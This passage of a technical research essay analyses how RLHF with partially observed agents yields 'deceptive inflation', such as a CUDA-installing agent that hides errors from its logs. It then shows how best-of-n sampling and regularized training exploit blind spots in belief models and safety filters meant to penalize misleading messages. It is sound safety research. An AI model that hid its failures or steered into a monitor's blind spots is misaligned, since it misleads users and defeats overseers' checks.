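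$$\big[\bar E^+(\pi_{\text{obs}}) - \bar E^+(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\bar E^-(\pi^*) - \bar E^-(\pi_{\text{obs}})\big] = \big[J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{obs}}) - J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*)\big] + \big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{obs}})\big].$$

Both brackets on the right are positive, so at least one on the left must be too. If the first bracket on the left is positive, the policy meets the definition of deceptive inflation, and if the second is, it meets the definition of overjustification. In the CUDA example with even odds, hiding errors makes the agent look better by 1 and leaves the user 0.5 worse off, and overestimation rises by the full 1.5.

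The policy that looks best is sometimes the best, so the theorem does not establish that partial visibility always leads training to a suboptimal policy. The theorem also depends on the comparison with $\pi^*$. The proof would work for any reference policy that is truly better and looks worse, but not for an arbitrary one, and Emmons tells Filan that he believes the theorem would then fail. Filan points out that, with this baseline, an agent can give people false beliefs without counting as deceptive, provided that the best policy would mislead them at least as much.

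A second example shows that the two failures can coincide. An agent installs Python and then NumPy, a numerical library. A failed attempt to install NumPy always leaves an error in the log, but a successful one leaves no message unless the agent switches on a long log that the user doesn't want to read. Half of the attempts succeed, and the best policy is to attempt the installation without the long log. If the evaluator sees only the Python message and is 90 per cent sure that NumPy is installed too, training selects an agent that stops after Python. If the evaluator is only 10 per cent sure, training selects an agent that uses the long log. Training never selects the quiet attempt, because stopping after Python produces the same log as a quiet success and carries no risk of a visible error.

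The agent that stops after Python meets both definitions. It counts as overjustification, even though the agent has shown the evaluator nothing, because the best policy has a small underestimation error, 0.25 on average, and stopping has none. The term therefore covers more than agents that make an extra effort to display their work.

Agents can also learn to hide bad luck. In one appendix example, an agent sometimes starts in a bad state by chance. RLHF can train it to forgo a later reward because collecting it would reveal the bad start.

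Lang and colleagues checked the thresholds with a simulated evaluator. They fitted a reward model to its choices, computed the best policy for that model, and varied the penalties and the evaluator's beliefs. The agent's behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicts in the CUDA example, and in all but four settings of the NumPy example. These simulations confirm the algebra but don't involve language models or real people.

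### What correct beliefs leave undetermined

An obvious remedy is to put the evaluator's actual beliefs into the inference. The program then looks for a return function that, after averaging through $B$, reproduces the evaluator's choices. Theorem 5.2 identifies every return function that fits:

$$\tilde G = G + G' + c, \qquad \text{with } B G' = 0,$$

where $c$ is a constant and $G'$ must be obtainable by giving each state a reward and adding the rewards up over the run. Lang and colleagues call the set of possible $G'$ the ambiguity. The evaluator's choices depend on $G$ only through $BG$, so if $BG'$ is zero, a person with values $G + G'$ would make exactly the same choices. The constant is harmless, since it doesn't affect which policy is best, but $G'$ can affect it.

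The CUDA example has such an ambiguity. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent set errors to be discarded, and both kinds of success are worth 11. If the evaluator considers them equally likely, the feedback is equally consistent with a value of 111 for success with errors discarded and −89 for success without, because the average is still 11. An agent trained on those values would discard errors every time. More comparisons of the same logs would not resolve the ambiguity, but including the agent's commands in the logs would.

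Feedback can sometimes determine values even when some logs are ambiguous. In the NumPy example, the evaluator can't tell a quiet success from stopping early. But returns are sums of rewards for individual states, so feedback on the other logs determines the value of stopping, and feedback on the ambiguous log then determines the value of a quiet success. In another example, two hidden states look identical but differ in how long the evaluator waits for the next informative observation, so feedback on short and long waits separates their values.

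Lang and colleagues compared ordinary RLHF with a version that knows the simulated evaluator's beliefs. They used four settings, all with $r = 1$.

| Task and chance of success | Evaluator's belief on seeing the ambiguous log | Ordinary RLHF learns to | RLHF with correct beliefs learns to | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 0.5 | 0.5 that a failure is hidden | Hide errors | Hide errors | Log errors |
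| CUDA, 0.1 | 0.9 that a failure is hidden | Attempt and log errors | Stop after driver | Stop after driver |
| NumPy, 0.5 | 0.9 that NumPy is installed | Stop after Python | Install quietly | Install quietly |
| NumPy, 0.5 | 0.1 that NumPy is installed | Use the long log | Install quietly | Install quietly |

Modeling human beliefs correctly led to the best policy in three of the four settings. In the first, the agent still learned to hide errors, which Lang and colleagues attribute to the remaining ambiguity. The second setting has the same kind of ambiguity, and they attribute the success there to luck. So only the two NumPy results support the claim that a correct belief model is enough, because they have no remaining ambiguity.

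When several return functions fit the feedback, correctly modeling the evaluator's beliefs can lead to a worse choice than ordinary RLHF. Suppose options $a$ and $b$ look identical to the evaluator and are each worth 1, while option $c$ is visibly different and worth 2. Ordinary RLHF correctly chooses $c$. If the evaluator considers $a$ and $b$ equally likely, a program that models those beliefs correctly might still assign 5 to $a$ and −3 to $b$, because these values average 1 and so fit the feedback perfectly. The agent would then choose $a$. Lang and colleagues suggest looking for methods that act cautiously when the feedback leaves this kind of ambiguity.

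Learning the right values also doesn't correct the evaluator's beliefs. In the second setting, the agent does what the user wants and stops after the driver, but the evaluator remains 90 per cent sure that it hid a failure. On average, the evaluator underestimates the return by 5.4. Deceptive inflation covers only overestimates, so it doesn't include this case. A belief-relative guarantee that listed the proposition "the agent hid a failure" could forbid the same behaviour, depending on what the evaluator believed beforehand. So a developer who models beliefs correctly to learn what people value still needs a separate check on whether the agent misleads them.

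### How far the robustness result reaches

Nobody will know $B$ exactly. Suppose the developer uses $B + \Delta$ instead, where the size of the error, $\|\Delta\|$, is at most $\rho$. This norm is the largest factor by which $\Delta$ can stretch a vector, so it measures the worst case over the whole matrix. The program infers the return function $\tilde G$ whose apparent returns, computed with the wrong beliefs, come closest to the evaluator's real ones. Theorem 5.4 states that if the ambiguity is zero and $\rho$ is small enough,

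$$\|\tilde G - G\| \le \rho \cdot \|G\| \cdot Q, \qquad Q = XY\,(12XY^2 + 1).$$

Here $Y$ is the norm of $B$ restricted to returns that are sums of state rewards, and $X$ is one over the square of the smallest factor by which this restricted $B$ scales a vector's length. If $B$ shrinks some difference in value almost to zero, $X$ is very large. In the appendix, "small enough" means that $\rho$ is at most $Y$ and at most $-Y + \sqrt{Y^2 + 1/(2X)}$.

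The same bound limits the error in the estimated value of every policy. Lang and colleagues note that this yields a bound on regret, which is how much the user loses when the agent follows the best policy for $\tilde G$ instead of the best policy for $G$. They don't write out the regret bound, but the first policy can be overvalued by at most the original bound and the second undervalued by at most the same amount, so the loss is at most $2\rho\,\|G\|\,Q$.

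An example from the appendix makes it possible to see how tight this is. An agent has two actions, worth −1 and 2. After a noisy observation, the evaluator assigns probability $q = 2/3$ to the action that the observation indicates and 1/3 to the other. The two observations then appear to be worth 0 and 1, and a developer who knows $q$ can recover the true difference of 3. A developer who believes that the probability is $\hat q$ infers a difference of

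$$3 \cdot \frac{2q - 1}{2\hat q - 1}.$$

If $q$ is 0.95 and the developer uses 0.92, the inferred difference is 3.2, which is close to the true difference. If $q$ is 0.55 and the developer uses 0.52, the belief error is the same size, but the inferred difference is 7.5. If $q$ is 0.52 and the developer uses 0.48, the inferred difference is −3, and training selects the worse action.

For $q = 2/3$, the formula gives $X = 9$, $Y = 1$ and $Q = 981$. The theorem then holds for $\rho$ up to about 0.027, which corresponds to misjudging $q$ by less than 0.014. If the developer overstates $q$ by 0.01, the bound on the error in the inferred returns is almost 20 times the size of $G$, although the actual error is about 5 per cent. A simpler bound in the appendix, for square and invertible belief matrices, limits the error to 36 per cent. For $q = 0.55$, the theorem holds only for misjudgements up to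 about 0.001, and $Q$ exceeds 120,000. The theorem therefore proves that the inferred returns become accurate as the belief model does, but a developer couldn't use the constant as a safety margin.

The other conditions are also demanding. The theorem requires zero ambiguity, so it doesn't apply to the CUDA example. Whenever observations are deterministic and two different runs produce the same observation, $B$ alone can't be inverted, and the ambiguity vanishes only if the assumption that returns are sums of state rewards rules out every alternative. The error must also be small over the whole matrix, so the developer's model of the evaluator can't be badly wrong on even one log. If the model is perfect on every log but one, and on that log assigns 0.4 of the probability to the wrong run, $\|\Delta\|$ is about 0.57. As with the general error bound, a low average error is not enough. Finally,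 $B$ describes a single evaluator, but beliefs differ from person to person.

Lang and Forré later extended the analysis of ambiguity to their feature-based model, which includes the belief matrix as a special case. They prove that the ambiguity disappears if the true features of every possible run are a weighted sum of features that the person believes are present in some set of observations.

Suppose that the only features are "CUDA installed" and "errors discarded", and that the evaluator sees only successful installations. On an ordinary log, the evaluator believes the strengths are (1, 0.5), and that single observation can't separate the value of the two features. If the evaluator also sees one run in which the log shows the agent discarding errors, the believed strengths there are (1, 1). The remaining case, (1, 0), equals twice the first belief minus the second, so the two observations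 together are enough to separate the features' values.

This small model also still works when the developer is moderately wrong about what the evaluator believes. Suppose CUDA is worth 10, discarding errors is worth -1, and the evaluator's actual belief on the ordinary log is (1, 0.6). A developer who assumes 0.5 instead of 0.6 infers that CUDA is worth 9.8 and that discarding errors is worth -0.8, so the agent still learns not to discard them.

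## Why optimization finds the errors of the belief model

A belief model with a low average error can still be badly wrong about a few outputs. Readers will rarely see those outputs if the AI picks what to send at random, but they may see mostly those if a search or training process selects outputs for high reward.

Suppose an AI can answer a buyer with any of 10,000 messages. All are equally likely under the base distribution, the ordinary range of outputs on which researchers measured the belief model's accuracy with real people. The model predicts the effect of 9,990 messages exactly. The other 10 are blind spots. Each raises the buyer's misbelief about some proposition from 0.2 to 1, but the model predicts no change. The model error is therefore 0.8 on each blind spot and averages 10 × 0.8 / 10,000 = 0.0008 over all messages. All 10,000 messages pass the filter. Suppose also that the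 blind spots earn the highest reward, perhaps because the false belief makes a sale more likely.

The simplest way to optimize is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the AI drafts $n$ messages at random and sends the one with the highest reward. A larger $n$ means more optimization pressure, because it favours high-scoring messages more strongly. The AI sends a blind spot whenever the drafts include at least one, which happens with probability $1 - 0.999^n$.

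| Drafts, $n$ | Chance that the buyer gets a blind spot | Expected model error | $n$ × average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.076 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.51 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 0.80 | 8 |

The belief model and its average error on ordinary messages are the same in every row. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, derive the same formula for a system that discards drafts a learned safety filter rejects and sends the highest-scoring draft that remains. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of ordinary outputs wrongly pass the filter and outscore everything else, then $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ drafts are enough to select one of them with probability at least $1 - \delta$. In the example, about 3,000 drafts give a 95 per cent chance. This can happen however small the average errors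 of the filter and the reward are, if there are enough drafts.

### The density-ratio bound

Write $p(a)$ for the probability of output $a$ under the base distribution and $q(a)$ for its probability under the optimized system. The density ratio is $q(a)/p(a)$, or how many times more likely optimization has made that output. If it never exceeds some number $K$, then

$$\sum_a q(a)\,e(a) \;\le\; K \sum_a p(a)\,e(a).$$

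The expected model error under the optimized system is at most $K$ times the average error that researchers measured.

For best-of-$n$ sampling, $K$ is at most $n$ for any reward. An output can be selected only if it is among the drafts, and the chance that $a$ is among $n$ drafts is at most $n\,p(a)$. The last column of the table gives the resulting bound. At 100 drafts it is nearly exact, 0.08 against a true value of 0.076. At 1,000 it is looser, because several blind spots often turn up among the same drafts and the AI can send only one. At 10,000 it is useless because it exceeds 1, which no model error can do.

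The exact probabilities show where the pressure falls. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that if no two outputs have the same reward,

$$q(a) = F(a)^n - F^-(a)^n,$$

where $F(a)$ is the chance that an ordinary output scores no higher than $a$, and $F^-(a)$ the chance that it scores strictly lower. When each individual output is very improbable, the density ratio is close to $n F(a)^{n-1}$, the form that *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives. With 100 drafts, the highest-scoring output becomes 100 times more likely and one at the 99th percentile of reward 37 times more likely, while one at the median practically disappears. Almost all that matters is how accurate the belief model is on the outputs with the highest rewards, and an average over ordinary outputs contains little information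 about those.

The density-ratio bound also limits only the expected error. A buyer shown the best of 100 drafts has an expected model error below 0.08, but in the example this means a 9.5 per cent chance of being badly misled and a 90.5 per cent chance of no error at all. A belief-relative guarantee is supposed to hold for every permitted output, and a bound on the average can't restore that.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use a related bound that replaces the largest density ratio with $C$, its average under the optimized system:

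$$\sum_a q(a)\,e(a) \;\le\; \sqrt{C \sum_a p(a)\,e(a)^2}.$$

Suppose all the blind spots earn one reward and all other messages earn a lower one. At 1,000 drafts, $C$ is about 400 and the mean squared error is 0.00064, so the bound is 0.506, almost exactly the true value. For best-of-$n$ sampling with a learned reward, Huang and colleagues prove that the loss from overfitting to errors grows at most like the square root of the product of $n$ and the mean squared error. They also construct cases in which the loss grows that fast, apart from logarithmic factors, so the growth is not just the result of a loose proof.

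Training can produce much larger density ratios than sampling. Developers often train a language model to maximize reward minus $\beta$ times a penalty for departing from the base distribution. The ideal solution makes the probability $q(a)$ of sending message $a$ proportional to $p(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$, where $p$ is the base distribution and $r$ is the reward, so the ratio $q(a)/p(a)$ can grow exponentially in $1/\beta$. Suppose that the base model sends a blind spot once in 1,000 messages, and that blind spots earn a reward of 1 and other messages 0. The trained system then sends a blind spot 13 per cent of the time with $\beta = 0.2$ and 96 per cent of the time with $\beta = 0.1$.

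### When reward depends on what people believe

So far we have assumed that the belief model's blind spots earn the highest reward. This tends to be true when the reward, such as sales or approval ratings, depends on real people's beliefs and only the penalty depends on the model's predictions.

Take one proposition for which a false belief helps the sale. Let $\Delta(a)$ be the real rise in misbelief about it and $\hat\Delta(a)$ the predicted rise. Suppose the AI earns $c\,\Delta(a)$ from the false belief and pays a penalty of $w\,\hat\Delta(a)$. Its score is then

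$$c\,\Delta(a) - w\,\hat\Delta(a) = c\,\big(\Delta(a) - \hat\Delta(a)\big) + (c - w)\,\hat\Delta(a).$$

If $w$ equals $c$, the second term vanishes and the score is proportional to the amount by which the model underestimates the harm. A plain lie that raises misbelief by 0.8, and whose effect the model predicts correctly, scores 0, the same as a message that changes nothing. A message that raises misbelief by 0.8 through a blind spot, where the model predicts no change, scores $0.8c$. If $w$ exceeds $c$, the best-scoring output misleads the buyer while the model predicts that it informs them. A filter has a similar effect. It caps $\hat\Delta(a)$ at the tolerance $\tau$, so whatever the AI earns from false beliefs beyond $c\,\tau$ comes from model error.

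A seller also earns rewards by telling buyers useful things, so optimization can help buyers before it harms them. Suppose the 9,990 accurate messages lower the buyer's misbelief by amounts spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, and more informative messages earn more, though still less than the blind spots. With one draft, the buyer's misbelief falls by 0.10 on average. The average fall is largest, at 0.17, with 13 drafts, and beyond about 220 drafts misbelief rises on average. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) calls this pattern reward hacking, in which the true reward first rises with optimization and then falls while the measured reward keeps rising. The paper compares it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

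Khalaf and colleagues describe three other patterns: steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. The last one appears in the original example if a single accurate message outscores every blind spot. In that case, the chance that the buyer gets a blind spot peaks at about 72 per cent near 2,400 drafts. It falls to 37 per cent at 10,000 drafts and almost to zero at 100,000, because by then the drafts nearly always include the accurate message. The danger therefore depends on which outputs have the highest rewards. According to Wachi and colleagues, the chance of selecting a blind spot approaches 100 per cent as the number of drafts grows if blind spots continue to appear at reward levels that accurate outputs hardly ever reach.

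An honest message may well be the most persuasive one if the seller's house is excellent, but probably not if the house is poor.

### When reward is unrelated to belief

Now suppose that the AI is rewarded for something unrelated to the buyer's beliefs, such as correct spelling, and that blind spots are as common among high-scoring messages as among others. Each of the $n$ drafts is equally likely to be the winner, so the chance that the winner is a blind spot is 0.1 per cent whether $n$ is 1 or 10,000, even though the density ratio of the top message grows with $n$.

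More optimization does concentrate the risk. A system that barely optimizes misleads about one buyer in a thousand, while a system that searches all 10,000 messages sends every buyer the same message, which has a one-in-a-thousand chance of misleading them all.

Few rewards are entirely unrelated to belief. An AI rewarded for shorter answers gains nothing from false beliefs, but short answers leave out qualifications, and some readers will fill the gaps wrongly. Others would have skimmed a longer answer and missed the qualifications anyway, so the correlation between reward and false beliefs could be positive or negative. A developer who wants to rely on the two being unrelated has to measure that correlation.

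### When the system only minimizes predicted misbelief

A developer might drop the task reward and select the message with the lowest predicted misbelief. This removes any gain from deceiving people, but the selected message still tends to be one whose misbelief the model has underestimated.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied this effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is correct on average, the chosen option is on average worth no more than its estimate and usually less. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a two-step proof, which works for misbelief with the signs reversed. Let $\hat a$ be the message with the lowest predicted misbelief and $a^*$ the one with the lowest real misbelief. Then

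$$m(\hat a) - \hat m(\hat a) \;\ge\; m(a^*) - \hat m(\hat a) \;\ge\; m(a^*) - \hat m(a^*).$$

The first step holds because no message has lower real misbelief than $a^*$, and the second because none has lower predicted misbelief than $\hat a$. If the predictions are right on average, the last expression averages zero, so the real misbelief of the chosen message is on average at least as high as predicted.

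When all the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, Smith and Winkler find that the chosen option's estimated value exceeds its true value by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten. With 10,000 options, the gap would be about 3.85. Suppose the buyer's misbelief starts at 0.2, every available message would raise it to 0.3, and the model's predictions scatter around 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the guarantee allows misbelief to rise by at most 0.05, every message breaches it. The filter still passes a random message 16 per cent of the time, and it passes the message with the lowest predicted misbelief out of ten 82 per cent of the time. The lowest prediction out of 10,000 is about 0.11, so that message appears to reduce the buyer's misbelief substantially.

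This selection does no extra harm, since all the messages were equally bad, but it makes the prediction useless as evidence. The gap shrinks when the messages differ in quality, because the one chosen then tends to be the one that is actually best. It also shrinks when the errors are positively correlated. If the model underestimates misbelief by 0.1 for every message, the ranking is unaffected, though every prediction is still wrong by 0.1.

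Selection makes people worse off when the model is less reliable about some messages than others. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on optimizing imperfect measures, gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth 10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of 2. The other five are worth −20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 100. The estimates are correct on average, but a bad action has the highest estimate about 90 per cent of the time. For a belief model, the noisy group might be messages in an unfamiliar format or on an unfamiliar subject. A system that minimizes predicted misbelief would select these messages too often, even though it has no reason to mislead anyone.

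### What low test error guarantees

Machine-learning researchers have studied the same problem for reward models, which learn to predict how much people value an output. Lukas Fluri and colleagues (ICML 2025) ask when a reward model with low error leads to a good policy. They call a data distribution safe if every reward model with an average error of at most $\epsilon$ on it leads to a policy with regret below some limit $L$. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best one, as a share of the gap between the best policy and the worst. They use the term error-regret mismatch for cases where a reward model has low error but the policy that maximizes it has high regret.

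Low error does guarantee something. If the data distribution gives every possible action in every situation some probability, then a small enough $\epsilon$ makes it safe. But "small enough" depends on the rarest action. For a single choice among a fixed set of messages, their condition reduces to

$$\epsilon < \frac{p_{\min}\, L}{\sqrt 2},$$

where $p_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest message and $\epsilon$ is a share of the reward's range. With 10,000 equally likely messages and a regret limit of 0.5, $\epsilon$ must be below 0.000035. An average error of 0.0008, which most developers would be delighted with, is over 20 times too large. The rarest message matters because the whole error could fall on it. An average error of 0.0008 is compatible with an error of 8, eight times the full range, on one message in 10,000. Fluri and colleagues show that their condition is tight up to a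 factor of $\sqrt 2$, so a cleverer proof would not help much.

Their negative results hold $\epsilon$ fixed instead. The data distribution is unsafe if a policy with regret of at least $L$ uses only actions whose total probability in the data is below $\epsilon$. This is because some reward model assigns very high rewards to those rare actions, is accurate everywhere else, and still passes the test. Their example is a chatbot whose training data includes refusals of dangerous requests but hardly any harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space. A reward model could rate such an answer highly with almost no effect on its average error.

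Better test data can't always solve this. If there are at least $1/\epsilon$ bad policies that have no actions in common, every data distribution is unsafe, because the probabilities add up to 1 and at least one of the policies must have a probability of $\epsilon$ or less. The same argument applies to beliefs. Suppose there are 1,000 distinct ways to mislead a reader, through different implications, omissions or arrangements of true facts. Whatever mix of messages the researchers test, at least one of these ways makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of it. A belief model that is wrong by 0.8 on those messages and right on all others has an average error of at most 0.0008.

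Fluri and colleagues also consider regularized training, which penalizes the policy for departing from a reference policy, usually the language model before reward training. They prove that if the data covers every action and the reference policy isn't already the best available under the true reward and the penalty, a small enough error guarantees that training ends with lower regret than the reference policy had. But for any fixed error and penalty strength, training can still go wrong if the data gives a low enough probability to the actions of a worst-case policy. They prove a version of this for the usual form of RLHF, which includes such a penalty, on the condition that for every prompt there is some bad answer the reference policy is very unlikely to give. They expect this condition to hold for language models, since there are vastly more possible answers than likely ones.

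This worst-case analysis shows that a bad reward model could pass the test, but not that ordinary training would produce one. Fluri and colleagues point out that deep learning often does better than the worst case. They describe their results as weak evidence that current alignment methods are not mature enough for high-stakes uses.

### From reward models to belief models

Fluri and colleagues' positive results also apply when a belief model is used as a training penalty. Suppose the developer knows the task reward $r(a)$ exactly and subtracts from it $w$ times the largest predicted rise in misbelief. The true score subtracts $w$ times the largest real rise instead. By the error bound, the two scores differ by at most $w \cdot \max_i (e_i(a) + e_i^0)$. If this bound is small enough on average, relative to the range of the score, the guarantees apply to the combined score of reward and penalty.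 The average must be taken over both readers and messages, because the same message can mislead one reader and inform another.

The negative results need an extra step to apply to belief models. When a reward model wrongly gives an output a very high reward, the optimizer selects the output because of that error. A blind spot in a belief model only removes a penalty. The predicted rise in misbelief is zero for a misleading message in the blind spot, but it is also zero for thousands of honest messages, so the task reward has to give the optimizer a reason to prefer the misleading one.

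Suppose the best honest message earns a task reward of 0.5 and leaves misbelief unchanged, while a blind spot raises misbelief by 0.8, and $w$ is 1. If the blind spot earns a task reward of 0.7, its true score is −0.1 but its modelled score is 0.7, so the optimizer selects it. If it earns 0.4, its modelled score is 0.4, so the optimizer selects the honest message even though the belief model has the same error. The argument therefore assumes that some blind spot earns more than the best honest message, which is plausible when reward depends on real people's beliefs but not otherwise. Wachi and colleagues' analysis fits a filter more closely because it treats the error that admits a bad output separately from the reward that selects it.

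The results on regularized training also apply less strongly to belief models. They rely on reward models that assign very large rewards to rare outputs, and a belief model can't make an error of that kind because beliefs lie between 0 and 1. If the model has the reader's prior right, its error changes the score by at most $w$. With $w = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this makes a blind spot at most about 22,000 times more likely relative to accurately predicted messages. An increase that large is enough to make a blind spot common if it covers 0.1 per cent of ordinary messages. But if training with an accurate model would have produced messages in the blind spot one time in a billion, the error still leaves them rarer than one in 45,000. If the developer also learned the task reward from data, errors in that reward have no such limit, and the original result applies to them.

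No extra step is needed if the system only minimizes predicted misbelief. The belief model then is the reward model, with the sign reversed.

### A system with no intent to deceive

One might object that an AI will look for blind spots only if it wants to deceive people, so a developer who trains an AI without that desire need not worry.

Best-of-$n$ sampling can find the belief model's errors without representing the buyer, the belief model or the truth. It draws messages at random, compares their rewards and sends the one with the highest reward. At 1,000 drafts, it sends a blind spot 63 per cent of the time. *Goodhart's Curse* gives the more general example of a genie that grants wishes and does not intend to thwart anyone. The genie searches for outcomes that score very highly on the wish as stated, and those are disproportionately outcomes where the wording fails to capture what the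 person wanted. In much the same way, natural selection produced harmless flies that look like wasps without the flies needing to know anything about birds, because those that birds mistook for wasps survived more often.

The objection is right that selection without intent favours blind spots only if something makes them score well, and nothing does when reward is unrelated to belief. *Goodhart's Curse* acknowledges that nobody has worked out the exact conditions under which optimizing a proxy goes wrong. For example, if the proxy and the true value follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation, choosing the option with the highest proxy is still the best strategy, though the result is less good than it looked.

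Intent would still make matters worse. Best-of-100 sampling can make a message at most 100 times as likely as before, however lucrative it is. But an AI that understands both the buyer and the filter could exploit a blind spot on its first attempt, even with a message that random drafting would almost never produce. For such a system, the number of drafts $n$ no longer measures the optimization pressure, so a bound based on $n$ would badly understate the risk.

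### Better belief models

Another objection is that belief models will improve until their remaining errors no longer matter. For a fixed amount of optimization, a good enough belief model does make the danger negligible, as Fluri and colleagues' positive results confirm. If only one message in 100,000 were a blind spot, instead of one in 1,000, the AI would need 100,000 drafts instead of 1,000 to have a 63 per cent chance of sending one.

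But the amount of optimization isn't fixed. With 10,000 drafts, the chance of sending a blind spot stays below 1 per cent only if no more than about one message in a million is a blind spot. Extra drafts take only computing time, whereas each check of the belief model against reality requires a person to read a message and report what they now believe. In the example, a developer could test all 10,000 messages on people and remove the ten bad ones, but real systems have far too many possible messages for this. A vocabulary of just 1,000 words gives $10^{60}$ strings of 20 words, and even if only a tiny share of them make sense, nobody could test them all.

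The remaining errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly across outputs. Researchers fit belief models to common outputs, so the models improve most on those. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how strong optimization pushes an AI towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. If each round of improvement removes the errors that the last optimizer found, a stronger optimizer may find rarer ones.

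Developers can build the AI and the belief model from the same language model, but the two won't necessarily improve together. A language model can become better at writing persuasively without becoming better at predicting what persuades people. Pohl and colleagues found that newer or more capable models did not always predict people's stances more accurately. The AI and the belief model may also share the language model's mistakes. If it wrongly classifies a phrase as harmless, the belief model will miss the problem when it checks a message in which the AI used that phrase.

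*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also gives theoretical reasons for doubt. It argues that a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes an imperfect proxy for what people want will cause a catastrophe, unless an astronomical amount of information goes into specifying the proxy. This argument concerns an agent's whole objective, which is much broader than a list of beliefs about a house or a medicine, so a short list might need far less information. The paper also proves that a limited agent can do some good with an imperfect proxy, which suggests limiting the optimization as well as improving the model.

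The way a belief model's errors are reduced matters as much as the size of the reduction. Suppose one team halves the number of messages its belief model misjudges, from ten to five, while another team's model still misjudges all ten but with half the error on each, 0.4 instead of 0.8. Both models have an average error of 0.0004. With the first model, more than 99 per cent of the time, an AI that writes 10,000 drafts still raises the buyer's misbelief by 0.8, so the improvement has almost no effect. The second model predicts a rise of 0.4 for each of the ten messages, so a filter with a tolerance of 0.1 would block them all. If a third team reduced every error to 0.05 or less, no amount of optimization could produce an error larger than 0.05, even if the average stayed at its original 0.0008 or rose to 0.05.

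## What experiments show about optimizing against people and models of people

The argument so far rests on arithmetic and invented messages. To test it directly, researchers would have to train an AI against a belief model and then ask real people what they believe after talking to it. Several groups have done parts of this.

### Training a seller against an estimate of the buyer's beliefs

In October 2025, Abdulhai and colleagues trained a language model to play the seller in their house-showing task, with a second language model as the buyer. A third read the conversation and estimated which of the five listed features the buyer believed the house to have. Their measure, which they call belief misalignment, is

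$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(\hat m_i(a) - \hat m_i^0\big),$$

where $a$ is the whole conversation, $k$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of messages the seller sent. A positive score means that the buyer ended up further from the truth, according to the estimator.

In one sample conversation, the buyer initially believes that the house has all five features, and is wrong about the garage and the basement. The seller corrects both errors over three messages, so total misbelief falls from 2 to 0 and the score is −0.67. If the seller had corrected both in one message, the score would have been −2. An AI trained to minimize this score therefore does better by informing people in few messages, and an AI that has misled someone can bring its score closer to zero by sending more messages.

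Abdulhai and colleagues recruited 20 annotators to rate 60 conversations, 15 from each of four tasks, for deceptiveness on a scale from 1 to 5. Belief misalignment correlated with these ratings at 0.788, while the four rival measures correlated at between 0.584 and 0.738. With only 60 conversations, the 95 per cent interval around 0.788 runs from roughly 0.67 to 0.87, so the lead over the next-best measure may be due to chance.

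The annotators judged how deceptive a conversation looked, rather than taking the buyer's place and reporting whether they now believed there was a garage. The correlation is decent evidence that the measure is sensible on ordinary conversations, but it doesn't show the size of the errors $e_i(a)$, which the error bound depends on.

The trained sellers did much better by this measure. The table gives averages on held-out conversations. Abdulhai and colleagues rescaled the misalignment score to run from 0 to 1.

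| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, base model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Llama 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuned on filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Trained for task reward only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Trained for low misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The main result is the fall from 0.49 to 0.11, a 77.6 per cent reduction relative to the instruction-tuned version of Llama 8B, a small model from Meta. The reduction relative to the base model is 74 per cent.

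These percentages depend on how the scores were rescaled. Raw scores in the house task generally lie between −1 and 0.5. If the rescaling maps that range evenly onto 0 to 1, then 0.49 corresponds to a raw score of about −0.27 and 0.11 to about −0.84. Both would be negative, meaning that even the instruction-tuned seller left the buyer better informed on average, and the trained seller informed the buyer more. The training would still have helped, but "77.6 per cent less deception" would be a misleading description of the improvement.

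Task reward fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40, which Abdulhai and colleagues do not consider a significant sacrifice. With standard deviations of 0.21 and 0.26, a gap that size would be hard to attribute to chance even with only a hundred conversations per seller. But honesty may not have caused the drop, because the seller they trained purely for task reward also ended at 0.40. The seller they fine-tuned on filtered conversations, a much weaker form of optimization, kept its task reward and still reduced misalignment to 0.25.

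The seller was trained and graded with the same kind of estimator. Testing on held-out conversations guards against a seller that has memorized its training data, but not against one that has learned what the estimator gets wrong, since the estimator makes the same mistakes on new conversations. The best run appears to have been rewarded for low misalignment alone. The optimizer's curse applies most directly in this case, so the true score is probably worse than 0.11, by an unknown amount. The October 2025 version of the paper reports no human ratings of the trained seller's conversations. The simulated buyer, which the paper treats as a rational listener, was also not instructed to suspect deception.

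The appendix contains signs that the estimator makes exploitable errors. In a sample conversation, a patient says they don't want to exercise, and a nutritionist replies that exercise is one of the most effective ways to gain energy. The estimator's final output is that the patient no longer believes exercise gives people energy. That change accounts for half of the conversation's score of 0.33, which Abdulhai and colleagues interpret as moderate deception. The estimator seems to treat the patient's preferences as beliefs. After the nutritionist's first answer, which is only about protein, the estimate of the patient's beliefs is identical to the patient's list of preferences. A nutritionist trained against this estimator might learn to make patients sound enthusiastic, which would improve the score without teaching the patients anything.

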